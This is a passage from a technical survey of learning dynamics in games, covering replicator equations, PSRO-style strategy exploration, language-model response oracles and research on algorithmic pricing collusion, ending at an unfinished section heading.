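where $\theta$ is the step size. The probability of $i$ rises when the learner plays $i$ and falls when it plays anything else. Averaging over its choices, the expected change is

$$\theta\Big[x_i f_i (1-x_i) - \sum_{j\neq i} x_j f_j x_i\Big] = \theta\, x_i\,\big[f_i - \bar f\,\big],$$

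which is the replicator equation multiplied by $\theta$. Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that, as the steps shrink towards zero, the learner's actual path follows the replicator path. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) uses the same result for two players as the starting point for a new learning algorithm.

The replicator equation is a reliable guide to learning only when the learning steps are small. Suppose two Cross learners play the dilemma, each starting with a 10 per cent chance of playing tit for tat. That is above 1/17, so the equation predicts that they will learn to cooperate. If the payoffs are divided by 30 to fit the scale and the step size is 0.3, each game in which both play always defect cuts both probabilities by a tenth. There is a 38 per cent chance that both do so in all of the first six games, which leaves each with a 5.3 per cent chance of tit for tat, below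 the threshold. With much smaller steps, such runs average out. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) plots one noisy learning path against the smooth flow for a learner that updates after every five games, and it derives the replicator form only for learners that react weakly to payoffs.

Q-learning keeps a running estimate of what each option earns and usually picks the option with the highest estimate, while sometimes exploring others. In the common Boltzmann version, a *temperature* $\tau$ controls how often it explores. Tuyls and co-authors showed that the average path of such a learner follows the replicator equation with an extra term:

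$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a\,x_i\left[\frac{f_i-\bar f}{\tau} - \ln x_i + \sum_k x_k \ln x_k\right],$$

where $a$ is the learning rate. The first term favours options that earn more. The logarithms push towards rarely used options, as mutation does in biology, and they matter more at high temperatures.

Kaisers applied this equation to the six-trader auction, using the two-player approximation. Without exploration, 27.3 per cent of starting mixtures ended with everyone using GD. When the temperature started high and fell gradually, all 200 computed paths ended at the mixture of 73 per cent ZIP and 27 per cent MRE, where the traders earn more. He warns that the temperature must fall at a pace that suits the learning rate, because the mixture that the probabilities approach shifts as the temperature falls. He computed the paths from the equation and did not run Q-learning programs in the auction.

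In the dilemma, a little exploration removes the bad outcome, because the equation has no resting point near mutual defection at any temperature above about 0.18. At 0.2, a learner facing a constant defector would try tit for tat in 0.7 per cent of games. But if both learners try tit for tat, each loses slightly less by playing it, so they try it more often. If each adjusts fully to the other's last rate, the rates go from 0.7 per cent to 1.2, 1.8, 3.0, 8.0 and then 86 per cent. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) credits Leonardos and Piliouras with the general finding that exploration can change which equilibria are stable.

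Other learners follow replicator paths without settling. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* derives equations for two learners who may forget old results. The equations reduce to the ordinary replicator equations if both learners have perfect memory and are equally sensitive to rewards. In that case, if no strategy's probability approaches zero, the learners' average play over time is a Nash equilibrium, although their play at any moment may be far from it.

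These results cover learners that choose among a few options, update in small steps and face a fixed payoff matrix. An empirical game has few options and a fixed matrix if the learner chooses among the listed policies before each game, as when a firm decides every morning which trading program to run. Whether the steps are small depends on the learner. The results do not cover a neural network that is learning its moves inside the game. Most of the theory also concerns one-shot games in which actions do not change any underlying state, though *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* extends it to games with states.

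The two readings of a mixture, as shares of a population and as each learner's own probabilities, can also lead to different dynamics. Suppose half of a population of Cross learners use only tit for tat and half only defect. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes that a learner whose probability has reached 0 or 1 never changes it. The shares in this population therefore stay fixed. If every learner instead starts by playing each policy with probability one half, the average share of tit for tat is the same, but it grows. How the population changes thus depends on how the policies are spread across learners, not only on their average shares.

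### Where the forecast can fail for learning agents

The analysis treats each policy as fixed. The population's mix of policies changes, but tit for tat is the same program on day 1,000 as on day 1. If a trained network keeps learning, its payoffs in the table go out of date. Many programs do stay fixed once their owners deploy them, and for these the flow describes which programs owners adopt. For programs that keep learning, an analyst can list the learning rule itself as the strategy.

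**The two-policy table omits intermediate policies.** In that table, tit for tat takes over from most starting shares. But a policy that plays tit for tat until round ten and then defects earns more than tit for tat whenever either of them is present. It needs a share of 1/15 to spread in a population that always defects. Policies that defect from round nine or eight onward need 1/13 or 1/11, and the threshold rises to 1/3 for round four, so cooperation becomes harder to restart as defection begins earlier. A population that starts with every policy present can settle only at an equilibrium, and once the table includes the whole sequence, the only equilibrium is always defecting. An analyst can defend the shorter table by showing that the players cannot produce the missing policies, for example because they buy finished programs. Otherwise, the remedy is to search for policies that would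 beat the predicted outcome and add them to the table.

When a population changes by imitation, a strategy can jump from rare to common, but a missing one never appears. A neural network learns by gradient steps, adjusting its parameters a little at a time. It can reach policies that aren't in the payoff table, but it may never cross a stretch where every small change lowers its reward. For example, a network that plays tit for tat can gain 2 by making a small change, defecting in the last round, but no small change to a network that always defects will lead its partner to cooperate back.

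Suppose a learner chooses between two listed policies by storing one adjustable number $z$, picking tit for tat with probability $x = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and following the gradient of its expected payoff. Then $x$ changes at the rate $x^2(1-x)^2(f_1-f_2)$, while the replicator rate is $x(1-x)(f_1-f_2)$. The two rates always have the same sign, so two such learners that start with the same $x$ have the same basins as the replicator equation. The gradient learner differs only in speed, and is about a hundred times slower near $x = 0.99$. This argument does not cover a network whose parameters affect its behaviour in every situation at once.

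**The predicted learning speeds may be wrong.** A basic Q-learner updates its estimate only for the option it has just played. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) shows that the effective learning rate for an option is the common rate multiplied by the chance of choosing it. A learner that tries tit for tat once in 150 games learns its value 150 times more slowly than the equation assumes. A frequency-adjusted version of Q-learning corrects for this, and its path matches the equation more closely.

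Differences in learning speed between players can also change the outcome. Suppose the first player in the dilemma starts with a 20 per cent chance of playing tit for tat and the second with 3 per cent. The first player's probability falls, because its opponent mostly defects, and the second's rises. If they learn at the same speed, the second player's probability rises above 1/17 before the first's falls below it, and both end up cooperating. If the first player learns more than about seven times as fast as the second, its probability falls below 1/17 before the second's rises above it, and both end up defecting. The resting points do not depend on speed, so an analyst can report them with confidence, but can report basins of attraction only if they hold across a range of speeds.

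Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, observes that treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct when their policies are frozen and incorrect when all of them are learning at once. The replicator equation with one population per player accounts for part of this, since each population responds to the other's current mix. It leaves out how a player's behaviour within a game affects what its opponent learns from that game. For example, a seller who punishes a price cut may teach a learning rival to stop cutting prices, but a payoff table of finished policies doesn't include this effect. To include it, the analyst could simulate the two learners together from their starting points and record what each earns over the whole period, using a different table with a payoff for each pair of learning rules.

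## Adding new strategies by training against the current solution

A strategy outside the payoff table may easily beat the table's equilibrium, so the analyst has to keep adding strategies. Each one requires training and simulation, which makes it important to add the useful ones early. The problem of choosing which strategies to add is called strategy exploration.

Jordan, Schvartzman and Wellman (2010), in *Strategy Exploration in Empirical Games*, show how much the order matters with a symmetric two-player game of four strategies. These payoffs to the row player reproduce the pattern they describe:

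| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **2** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **3** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **4** | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Suppose the analyst adds the strategies in numerical order and solves the game each time:

| Listed strategies | Both players choose | Each earns | Best switch in the full game earns | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
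| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Each addition except the last makes the solution easier to beat. If the analyst instead adds the strategy that earns the most against strategy 1, which is strategy 4, a list of just those two contains the equilibrium.

Regret rises because the solver moves to a worse profile while a better one is still available. With strategies 1, 2 and 3 listed, both players could still choose strategy 1, for a regret of 3. That is the list's *minimum-regret profile*, the mixture of listed strategies with the lowest regret in the full game. Its regret can never rise as the list grows, because every earlier profile remains available. In this example, the minimum regret is 3, 3, 3 and then 0 as the list grows. The table alone isn't enough to compute this profile, since its regret depends on the payoffs to strategies outside the list.

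### Double oracle

In 2003, McMahan, Gordon and Blum turned repeated best-responding into an algorithm for a planning problem that they treated as a zero-sum game. Their *double oracle* method needs an *oracle* for each player, which is any procedure that returns a best response from the full game. The program solves the game over the current lists of strategies, finds each player's best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, adds both responses to the lists and solves again. It stops when neither response earns more than the equilibrium does. At that point neither player can gain by switching to any strategy in the full game, so the equilibrium over the lists is also an equilibrium of the full game. In a finite game the program must stop, because every earlier round adds at least one new strategy.

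Double oracle may have to add every strategy before it finds an equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has only one equilibrium, which uses all three options, so a run starting from rock adds paper, then scissors. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a run that started from the cooperative equilibrium would take nine additions to reach mutual defection. The survey by Bighashdel and colleagues cites a 2024 proof by Zhang and Sandholm that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of a game tree. The method is quick when some equilibrium uses few strategies and the best responses lead to them.

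A best response to the current equilibrium can be a bad strategy in general. In their 2022 study of strategy exploration, Wang and colleagues suspect that in small poker games, the later responses exploit one weakness of the current solution and play poorly otherwise. Such strategies still belong in the table, because without them the solution would keep its weakness.

### Policy-space response oracles

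For a complex simulator, nobody has a procedure that returns an exact best response. PSRO, the method of Lanctot and colleagues, trains an approximate one by deep reinforcement learning:

```
give each player a list containing one policy that moves at random
estimate the payoff table by simulation
repeat
    mixtures = meta-strategy solver(payoff table)
    for each player i
        create a new policy for player i
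        for many games
            draw a policy for every other player from its mixture
            play the game
            adjust the new policy to raise player i's reward
        add the new policy to player i's list
    simulate every combination that includes a new policy
until no new policy gains more than a set tolerance,
      or the budget runs out
```

Because the other players' policies stay fixed during training, any single-agent learning method will work. The learner doesn't know which opponent the program has drawn for a given game, but a policy with memory can often infer this from the opponent's play and adapt.

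The *meta-strategy solver* decides whom the new policy trains against. In double oracle this is always a Nash equilibrium. PSRO accepts any rule that turns the payoff table into a mixture, and some simple rules reproduce older algorithms:

| The new policy trains against | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| The opponent's newest finished policy | Iterated best response |
| All the opponent's finished policies, with equal weight | Fictitious play |
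| The opponent's equilibrium mixture | Double oracle |
| The opponent's policy that is still in training | Independent learning |

In rock-paper-scissors, iterated best response starting from rock adds paper, then scissors, then returns to rock and cycles forever. Like double oracle, it has found all three strategies after three policies, but its newest policy is always easy to beat. A method can therefore be good at finding strategies but bad at choosing a mixture of them.

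### Overfitting to particular opponents

Lanctot and colleagues wanted policies that would play well with opponents they had not trained against. To measure how well independent learners did this, they trained pairs of them on laser tag, a two-player video game in which each player sees only part of the map and scores by hitting the other twice with a beam. They repeated the training with different seeds, then compared the combined reward of two agents from the same run with that of two agents from different runs.

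They made the same comparison for a parallel version of PSRO, which trains a fixed number of policies per player at once, each against the policies below it in a hierarchy. With ten levels, the results were as follows, where "loss" is the share of reward lost by switching to a partner from another run:

| Map | Independent, same run | Independent, different runs | Loss | Parallel PSRO, same run | Parallel PSRO, different runs | Loss |
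|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% | 28.2 | 26.6 | 6% |
| Middle | 23.1 | 9.1 | 61% | 27.0 | 23.5 | 13% |
| Largest | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% | 18.7 | 15.9 | 15% |

The losses here are calculated from the average rewards. For the middle map, the paper reports losses of 62.5 and 8.2 per cent, which don't match its averages. Either way, PSRO removed most of the loss on all three maps.

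Parallel PSRO can do worse than independent learning when independent learners already play well with players from other training runs. In a game where both players only had to reach their destinations, independent learners lost just 2 per cent when paired with such players. With partners from their own run, they earned 108.7, while parallel PSRO earned 90.2. Adding levels to parallel PSRO also soon stopped helping. On the largest laser-tag map, the loss was 25 per cent with three levels, 16 per cent with five and 15 per cent with ten.

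PSRO can overfit too. If the equilibrium puts all its weight on one opponent policy, the new policy trains only against that one and may play badly against others that regain weight in a later equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues designed a solver for this problem, *projected replicator dynamics*, which follows the replicator equation in small steps but keeps each policy's weight at or above $\gamma/(K+1)$, where $\gamma$ is the exploration rate and $K+1$ is the number of opponent policies. With ten policies and $\gamma = 0.4$, each policy keeps at least 4 per cent of the training games.

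In Leduc poker, that exploration rate gave the lowest regret of the rates tested, and the replicator solver did better than two solvers taken from online learning. Neural fictitious self-play, an older method, ended with lower regret than PSRO, but PSRO won more from weak fixed opponents. The laser-tag experiment is good evidence that training against a mixture of policies reduces overfitting, but weak evidence for the floor in particular, because it compares the whole method with independent learning and not with PSRO trained against an exact equilibrium.

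### Choosing what to train against

Most later solvers also avoid training against the exact equilibrium. Some mix the equilibrium with equal weights on all policies or with earlier training targets. *Regularised replicator dynamics* stops searching for an equilibrium once regret within the table falls below a threshold, so the analyst can directly set how far the target may be from equilibrium.

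Other researchers train against the minimum-regret profile, because the equilibrium of a short list of strategies can have much higher regret. Wang and colleagues compared the two profiles on short lists drawn from generated zero-sum games with 200 strategies per player and payoffs between −1,000 and 1,000. In one game with nine listed strategies, the two players' regrets added up to 420 at the list's equilibrium and 17 at its minimum-regret profile. Finding the minimum-regret profile takes many best-response calculations, so the known practical method, anytime PSRO, is limited to two-player zero-sum games. Anytime PSRO is meant to make regret fall steadily from round to round. Wang and colleagues object that the minimum-regret profile improves steadily whichever solver chose the strategies, so steady improvement is no reason to train against it.

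Another approach adds a bonus to the learner's reward for being unlike the existing policies, which keeps the loop from producing near-copies. Early bonuses rewarded a new policy for having unusual payoffs against the listed opponents. Yao and co-authors pointed out in 2023 that spreading out the payoffs this way need not bring the list closer to containing an equilibrium. Their bonus instead favours policies whose behaviour no mixture of existing policies can reproduce. This widens the set of available mixtures, which cannot raise the minimum regret and may lower it.

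The learner's objective can also steer the search towards a particular kind of outcome. Wang and Wellman (2024) varied the solver and the learner's objective, and found that the objective was critical for reaching goals such as high total payoff. A payoff table built with such an objective shows what is possible, but it is biased evidence about what selfish players would do.

### Comparing solvers fairly

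Each solver generates its own list of policies, so comparing two of them means comparing two different games. Many studies scored each run by the regret of its own solver's mixture. Wang and colleagues show how this misleads with a small symmetric zero-sum game, again with payoffs to the row player:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| **B** | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| **C** | 3 | −2 | 0 |

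Double oracle and fictitious play both start with A and add C, which earns 3 against A. Double oracle's solution is now for both players to choose C, and either could gain 2 by switching to B. Fictitious play's solution is an even mixture of A and C, and a player could gain at most 1.5 by switching from it. The smaller gain makes fictitious play look better, although both methods have the same list of strategies.

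In the next round, double oracle adds B and reaches the equilibrium, in which both players choose B. Fictitious play adds C again, because C is still the best response to its even mixture. The mixture becomes one-third A and two-thirds C, and its regret falls to 1.37 without any new strategy. One round later, fictitious play adds B, so its list also contains the equilibrium, but its mixture still has a regret of 1.03.

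The remedy is to score every run's list with the same solver. In this example, Nash equilibrium gives both methods a regret of 2 when their lists are the same, and 0 once B is listed. Wang and colleagues recommend the available solver that gives the lowest regret across all the runs, because it comes closest to the minimum-regret profile. In Leduc poker, scoring each run with its own solver made projected replicator dynamics look far better than double oracle. When they scored both with the replicator solver, the two improved at similar rates early on, and the replicator version ended with a small, consistent lead.

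### What a round costs

Each round of PSRO requires computation for training, simulation and solving the table. Lanier and colleagues report that solving a two-player table takes milliseconds. Training one policy takes a roughly fixed amount of computation. The amount of simulation grows each round, because the new policies must be played against every old one.

If two players have $K$ policies each and both add one, the payoff table gains $2K+1$ cells. With ten policies each and 1,000 simulated games per cell, filling the new cells takes 21,000 games. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) used 10,000 training games per player per round in poker, or 20,000 for both. At these settings, from about the tenth round, simulating payoffs takes more games per round than training does. After 100 rounds, training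 would have used 2 million games and payoff simulation 10.2 million.

With $n$ players, adding one policy each creates $(K+1)^n - K^n$ new cells, or 331 for three players and 4,641 for four, again starting from ten policies each. Sampling methods that skip unimportant cells help most in these larger games. Training also adds compute, because every player needs its own run and a simulated game takes longer when a neural network is learning from it than when it is only playing.

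Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek reduce the number of training games by playing the current mixtures against each other once and training every player's response on the recorded games. With two players, this halves the number of training games. However, the recorded games include only what the current policies do, and a good response may involve moves they never make. This hardly mattered in Kuhn poker, a tiny game, but in the larger Leduc poker the method stalled at a higher regret than ordinary PSRO.

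The best fix was to have each player follow its half-trained new policy with probability $\delta$ during recording. At $\delta = 0.5$, this came close to ordinary PSRO while using 1 million training games instead of 2 million. Running every tenth round the ordinary way closed the remaining gap and would take 1.1 million games under the paper's budget. Each result averages only three random seeds.

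They also prove that the solution's regret is at most $\varepsilon + 2R\delta$ in two-player zero-sum games, where $\varepsilon$ is the error in the trained responses and $R$ is the range of the payoffs. At the best setting, $\delta = 0.5$, the term $2R\delta$ equals $R$, so every possible profile satisfies the bound. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments, not the theorem. The proof sketch also treats exploration as a single mixing of strategies, whereas the program explores separately at every state. With $\delta = 0.1$, a player who moves ten times would explore at least once in 65 per cent of games.

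### Training from a fixed dataset

Sometimes there is no simulator, only records of past play. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Wellman, 2026) adapts PSRO to this case. Verifying an equilibrium requires knowing what would happen if a player deviated, and the records may contain no example of that deviation. Nguyen and Wellman conclude that even verification is generally infeasible with such data, so they look for the profile most likely to have low regret.

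Their program trains several neural networks on the records, each of which predicts how the game will respond to a move. Where the networks disagree about the reward, the data are probably thin. The program then runs PSRO inside the learned model with three changes:

- A new policy's reward is the predicted reward minus a penalty for the networks' disagreement, which keeps it to familiar situations.
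- In some training games, mostly in early rounds, the opponent moves at random and the policy learns only to reduce disagreement. This favours policies whose possible counter-strategies the data also cover.
- The solver uses the highest and lowest payoff predictions to favour a mixture with a low worst-case regret.

They tested the method on a ten-turn bargaining game, using 500, 1,000 or 2,000 recorded games played either at random or by equilibrium policies. Over ten trials per setting, the method tended to reach lower regret in the actual game than earlier methods for fixed datasets. An analyst with only the recorded games could not measure that regret.

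### Language models that write the response

The oracle can also be a language model that writes a program. In 2025, Bachrach and co-authors asked a model for several candidate programs and kept the best. *Code-Space Response Oracles*, by Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), adds feedback. Each round, their program gives Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of the game and either the source code or a summary of the opponents in the current equilibrium mixture, and the model writes a Python function. In one version, if the function loses to the mixture, the model gets the function's score and up to ten chances to revise it. In another, the evolutionary search system AlphaEvolve produces and tests many variants in parallel.

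They ran 20 rounds on rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws, then played the resulting mixtures against 43 programs written by people, most of them for international competitions. The scores are wins minus losses per match:

| How the program finds responses | Average score against the 43 programs | Heaviest average defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Language model, one attempt | 130.2 | 66.7 |
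| Language model, revisions after a loss | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Language model with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |

The language model did far better than reinforcement learning, but that baseline was weak. Choosing every throw at random is the game's equilibrium and would score about zero in both columns. All four mixtures are therefore further from equilibrium than random play, at least against these opponents, though three of them win much more from the weaker programs. AlphaEvolve's worst defeat is the smallest, but it varied by about 20 either way across five runs, so its advantage over the revising version may be due to chance.

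Because each response is a readable program, the next model call can also read its opponents' code and look for a weakness. The loop is still PSRO, with a growing list of programs and a solver. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a language model instead repeatedly rewrites a single program that every player runs. This may produce good cooperation, but the loop doesn't test whether one player would gain by running a different program.

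### When to stop

The usual stopping test is to train a new policy against the current solution and see whether it earns more than the solution does. If it earns 5 more, the solution's regret in the base game is at least 5, apart from sampling error. If it earns no more, a better policy may still exist that the network could not represent or that training did not find, so the test gives only a lower bound on regret.

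Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program throws at random unless its opponent opens with one particular sequence of 15 throws, in which case it plays rock for the rest of the match. An opponent that knows the sequence gains 985 points in a 1,000-throw match. There are more than 14 million possible openings, and a learner that starts by throwing at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding the right one in 300,000 matches, so by the usual test the program would look like a perfect equilibrium strategy. A language model that could read the program's code might find the sequence immediately.

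A stronger test of the current solution trains several challengers, each for longer than the loop did. For games too large to solve exactly, Bighashdel and colleagues train three challengers from different random starting points, with 100,000 games each instead of 50,000, and keep the best. Adding a different kind of challenger, such as a known heuristic or a policy with search, would probably help more than adding a fourth trained the same way. The best challenger should also play new games before its gain is reported, because the highest of three noisy scores tends to overstate it.

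When training takes a lot of compute, researchers comparing solvers often measure regret against only the policies that the competing runs produced. Wang and colleagues checked this shortcut in poker, where they could compute exact regret. Fictitious play had higher true regret than the other methods, but the shortcut gave it lower regret. This can happen when one method's policies exploit another's but not vice versa.

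In their survey, Bighashdel and colleagues recommend calling the result of such a test a *resource-bounded Nash equilibrium*, meaning a profile that no challenger beat with a stated amount of effort. A write-up should therefore report the number of challengers, the training method and the training budget along with the regret. It should also define the regret measure, because PSRO papers often report *NashConv*, the sum of the players' regrets. In a two-player game, this sum can be up to twice the larger player's regret.

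### What holds outside zero-sum games

Double oracle's stopping argument applies to any finite game, with any number of players. If the payoffs and responses are exact and nobody can gain by switching, the profile is a Nash equilibrium. PSRO has a weaker guarantee. It converges to an equilibrium given enough rounds, as long as training has some chance of finding a profitable switch whenever one exists. That may take more rounds than is practical, and regret can rise along the way, even in zero-sum games.

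The result is much more useful in practice for two-player zero-sum games. A linear program finds the table's equilibrium quickly. If the two players' regrets add up to $\varepsilon$, each player's mixture guarantees, against any opponent, a payoff within $\varepsilon$ of the most that player could guarantee.

None of this carries over to games where the players' interests partly agree, or to most games with three or more players. No known method finds an equilibrium of such a table in polynomial time in every case. Low regret protects a player only if the others keep to the same profile. The starting policies can also determine which equilibrium PSRO finds. Suppose two friends are choosing a concert and each starts with Bach as the only strategy. Bach is the best response to Bach, so PSRO stops in the first round with a regret of zero. Stravinsky never enters the table, although both friends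 choosing it is also an equilibrium, and the second friend prefers it.

Researchers have responded by changing the type of solution the loop looks for. One version of PSRO converges to a correlated equilibrium, in which a referee's random draw coordinates the players. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria. Another version uses α-Rank and a modified response rule, and converges to a set of profiles among which an evolving population would keep moving. A game may still have several solutions of either type. An analyst can at least run the loop several times from different starting policies, merge the lists of policies, simulate the missing combinations and solve the combined table. This shows whether the runs found different equilibria, or whether a player could gain by switching from one run's solution to a policy from another run.

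## When the strategies are learning algorithms: studies of automated pricing

When agents keep learning while they play, the strategies on the list are learning rules with their starting points. Each payoff is a player's average over the whole period, counted from the first round,

$$u_i(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{i,t}\Big],$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two learning rules, $r_{i,t}$ is player $i$'s payoff in round $t$ and $T$ is the number of rounds.

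This average includes the lower earnings while a program learns. Suppose a seller can earn 0.223 per round by always charging the competitive price. A learning program earns 0.18 per round for the first 4,000 rounds, while it tries out prices, and 0.30 per round after that. It averages 0.18 over 3,000 rounds and 0.252 over 10,000 rounds. The program earns less than the competitive price would over any period shorter than about 6,200 rounds. Researchers have developed this idea most fully in automated pricing.

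### Sellers that learn to charge high prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers of similar products whose prices were set by Q-learning programs. Each program estimated the long-run profit from each of 15 prices, given both sellers' prices in the previous round. In the competitive outcome, where each seller maximises its own profit in a single round, both charge 1.47 and earn 0.223. In the monopoly outcome, where they maximise their joint profit, both charge 1.93 and earn 0.338. The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level without communicating. This took about 1.5 million rounds, or 43 years at one price change every 15 minutes.

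Some evidence comes from real markets. According to the literature review in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), German petrol stations in local markets with two sellers earned higher margins once both used pricing software, but not when only one did.

Most of these studies report some version of the *collusion index*,

$$\text{CoI} = \frac{\bar r - \bar r^N}{\bar r^M - \bar r^N},$$

where $\bar r$ is the sellers' average profit, $\bar r^N$ the competitive profit and $\bar r^M$ the monopoly profit. It is 0 per cent at the competitive outcome and 100 per cent at the monopoly outcome. Calvano and colleagues' programs scored between 70 and 90 per cent, measured after their behaviour had settled.

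The index measures profit, and sellers can earn high profits without any coordination. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, calculate that two sellers who pick at random from the same 15 prices earn 0.280 each, an index of 50 per cent. The index is high because nearly all 15 prices are above the competitive price. If the list is centred on the competitive price instead, random pricing earns 0.172, an index of −44 per cent.

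The programs start out by pricing at random. Calvano and colleagues' sellers discount future profit by 5 per cent per round, so profit earned after round 165 adds less than 0.1 per cent to the total they are trying to maximise. On average, the programs choose at random in more than 164 of those first 165 rounds. Any gain that matters to the sellers therefore comes from the choice of price list.

Calvano and colleagues also tested whether punishment sustained the high prices. They forced one seller to cut its price for a round. The other then cut its own, and both prices climbed back. Den Boer and colleagues show that this pattern is weak evidence of punishment, using an example with two prices, high and low. Suppose sellers A and B each price low only after a round in which A alone priced low. If A is forced to cut once, both price low in the next round and then return to the high price,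 which looks like punishment. But A never reacts when B cuts, so B could undercut A in every round.

### Would a seller choose Q-learning?

Den Boer and colleagues then ask whether a rational firm would use this program at all, and treat the choice of pricing algorithm as a one-shot game. Their alternative is Exp3, a well-known method that raises the probability of prices that have earned more. It comes with a limit on how far its earnings can fall short of the best single fixed price. They simulated each pairing 1,000 times and counted discounted profits from the first round. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the row seller's index is:

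| | Rival uses Exp3 | Rival uses Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Exp3** | 37% | 62% |
| **Q-learning** | 26% | 49% |

A seller earns more with Exp3 than with Q-learning, whichever of the two its rival uses, but both sellers would earn more if both used Q-learning than if both used Exp3. The choice of algorithm is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma. It is not an equilibrium for both sellers to use Q-learning, and adding more algorithms to the analysis cannot change that. Sellers need not settle on Exp3 either, since a third algorithm might earn more against it.

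The result depends on the discount factor. At 0.95, all four entries lie between 48 and 50 per cent, because neither program has time to learn. Den Boer and colleagues justify 0.9999 by assuming a yearly interest rate of 3.7 per cent and daily price changes. Half of the discounted weight then falls after the first 19 years, which is a long time for a firm to use one pricing program. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that competition agencies have no reason yet to be especially suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use them to carry out a cartel agreement or write them with collusive intent.

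### Luo and colleagues' payoff tables

Luo and colleagues give Q-learning a better chance. Their sellers train before they enter the market, as a real firm might, and then meet a rival they did not train with. The study proceeds as follows:

1. *Pretrain.* Two copies of an algorithm play the pricing game until their behaviour settles. For Q-learning, 500 such runs give 1,000 policies.
2. *Measure.* The two scores for each policy are its long-run profits against its training partner and against its best exploiter, averaged over all starting prices. A program can compute the best exploiter exactly because the policy is fixed.
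3. *Group.* *Robust colluders* are in the top third on both scores. *Exploitable colluders* are in the top third with their partner and the bottom third against the exploiter. *Weak colluders* are in the bottom third with their partner and the middle third against the exploiter.
4. *Pair with an update rule.* Each group comes with three learning rates, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005, which set how quickly the policy changes during play. A seller that starts from random estimates and learns at 0.5 makes ten options.
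5. *Sample games.* The program draws one policy for each option and plays every pair from 100 random starting prices. It repeats this 40 times with new draws. If a draw would match a policy with itself or its training partner, the program draws again.
6. *Analyse.* The researchers find the equilibria and compute each option's regret against the equilibrium that spreads its probability most evenly.

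They also draw a *best-response graph*. An option that earns 0.24 against a rival, when the best option earns 0.25, scores 0.96. The thickness of each arrow is the sum of these scores over all the sampled games. In the graph, robust colluders do better when they learn slowly, because learning erodes a policy that was already good. Exploitable colluders do better when they learn fast, because they can then stop being exploited.

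A game lasts 10,000 rounds in the main setting, or about three months of price changes at 15-minute intervals. The table below gives the most evenly spread equilibrium in each setting. The last column is calculated from the study's payoff tables, which are rounded to two decimals, so it is accurate to about five points.

| Sellers | Rounds | Costs per unit | Equilibrium choices | Index over the whole period |
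|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10,000 | 1 and 1 | 49% exploitable colluders, fast; 51% robust colluders, mixed speeds | 37% |
| Q-learning | 3,000 | 1 and 1 | 83% robust colluders, slow; 17% weak colluders, fast | 19% |
| Q-learning | 10,000 | 0.8 and 0.8 | About half robust colluders, slow; a quarter exploitable; a quarter weak, slow | 20% |
| Q-learning | 10,000 | 1 and 0.8 | High-cost seller: robust or exploitable colluders, slow. Low-cost seller: weak colluders, mostly slow | 27% |
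| UCB | 10,000 | 1 and 1 | Half exploitable colluders, half robust, both at rate 0.5 | 67% |
| Language model | 50 | 1 and 1 | 44% and 56% on two prompts that include records of earlier play | 70% |

The first setting also has a pure equilibrium, in which both sellers use exploitable colluders that learn fast. Luo and colleagues report an index of about 70 per cent for it, based on a running average over 100 rounds. The payoff table, which averages over all 10,000 rounds, gives about 50 per cent, and much of the difference is presumably because the sellers earn less while they are learning.

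That equilibrium depends on small payoff differences. Against a fast exploitable colluder, five of the ten options earn 0.28 per round to two decimals. When Luo and colleagues reran the game with five learning rates between 0.3 and 0.7, robust colluders at 0.3 and 0.5 replaced exploitable colluders in the equilibrium, with an index of around 40 per cent. Each payoff averages 4,000 runs, but those runs involve only 40 draws of policies, so with gaps this small, sampling error could easily produce a spurious equilibrium. The level of the index is much more reliable than the list of options that sellers choose.

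When the game is shorter, sellers have less time to adapt, so they prefer policies that are robust from the start. They also prefer such policies when the researchers lower the Q-learners' initial profit estimates from the monopoly level towards the competitive level. A learner with high estimates earns less than it estimated at whatever price it tries, so it keeps trying other prices, which gives cooperation more chances to form. With the lowest estimates, the only equilibrium has both sellers use robust colluders at the fast rate. In a game that offered both high and middling estimates, sellers chose the middling ones, and their payoffs imply an index of about 24 per cent.

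Luo and colleagues differ most sharply from Calvano and colleagues on sellers with unequal costs. Calvano and colleagues found an index of 75.9 per cent even when one seller's costs were twice the other's. Luo and colleagues conclude that collusion no longer persists in this case once sellers choose their strategies rationally, but their payoff table supports a weaker conclusion. In equilibrium the low-cost seller earns about 0.36 and the high-cost seller about 0.19, against competitive profits of 0.31 and 0.17. The resulting index of 27 per cent is no lower than the index for two sellers with equal costs of 0.8.

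### UCB and language-model sellers

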